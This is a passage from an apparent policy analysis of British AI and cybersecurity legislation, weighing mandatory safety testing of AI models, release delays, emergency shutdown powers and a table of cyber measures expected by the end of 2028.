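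Smith objects that the government introduced the clause so late that Parliament had only one real chance to examine it. The complaint is fair, since the clause creates a power to regulate one of the world's most important technologies. Consultation on the detailed rules would help, but they would be secondary legislation, which MPs and peers can usually only accept or reject.

Another objection is that strict rules could delay Britain's access to the best models, nearly all of which are American or Chinese. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. Defenders need those models too. OpenAI's tools helped find the PHP flaws in October. A new British rule that delayed a model attackers could already use from abroad would make the country less safe.

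The figures only modestly support that argument, since 93% of releases reached the UK without such a delay. They also don't isolate the effect of safety testing, because a company might hold back a product over privacy law or a shortage of computing power. A rule that let AISI test a model while the company released it to trusted defenders would avoid much of the problem.

The argument for a legal requirement is that a voluntary system depends most on the companies that are least likely to cooperate. A legal requirement could also guarantee access early enough for operators to prepare before release.

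A foreign developer with no British business could ignore any British rule, and criminals could still download its model. Downloadable models are also the ones whose safeguards criminals can most easily remove. Mandatory testing would therefore work best on large companies that already cooperate to some extent, though AISI can test downloadable models without permission.

Narayan said in October that the government would "legislate wherever necessary", and told AI companies not to release systems whose risks they cannot adequately control. The promise to legislate commits the government to very little, and the instruction to companies is only a request. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that some peers want to go further and give the government emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems. Such powers could stop a model running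 in a British data centre, but not one on a criminal's computer overseas.

### What could take effect before the end of 2028

| Measure | Position on 5 December 2026 | Likely effect by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| New duties in the Bill | The two Houses have yet to agree | Some in force, perhaps for less than a year |
| Powers over AI developers | Depend on the final Act and further rules | Possible, but mandatory tests may come later |
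| National Cyber Action Plan | Publication planned for 9 December | Early measures under way |
| Ransom payment ban | Proposed, needs legislation | Possible if ministers act in 2027 |
| NERV | Funding announced, no start date | Probably finding flaws, with slower repairs |
| Cyber Shield | Funding announced, no deployment date | Probably in trials, with national use less likely |

These dates are unofficial estimates. NERV has the best chance of helping soon, because it can build on the government's pilots and can warn an operator without changing anything on the operator's network. Cyber Shield needs much more trust, since a mistake could interrupt the service it is supposed to protect.

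If the Bill's main duties began in mid-2028, a six-month delay would push them past the end of the NCSC's forecast period. Even if they began on time, a company could report incidents from the first day but might need years to replace its old control equipment. But a sensible board will not wait for the deadline, and the prospect of a large fine could bring some of that work forward to 2027.

Preparing to respond would take less time than any of this. The NCSC and AISI are already studying how the government should handle a major incident involving AI agents. Such an incident could spread faster and more widely than the emergencies the government has planned for. Ministers and infrastructure operators could rehearse their response in 2027 without waiting for a new law.
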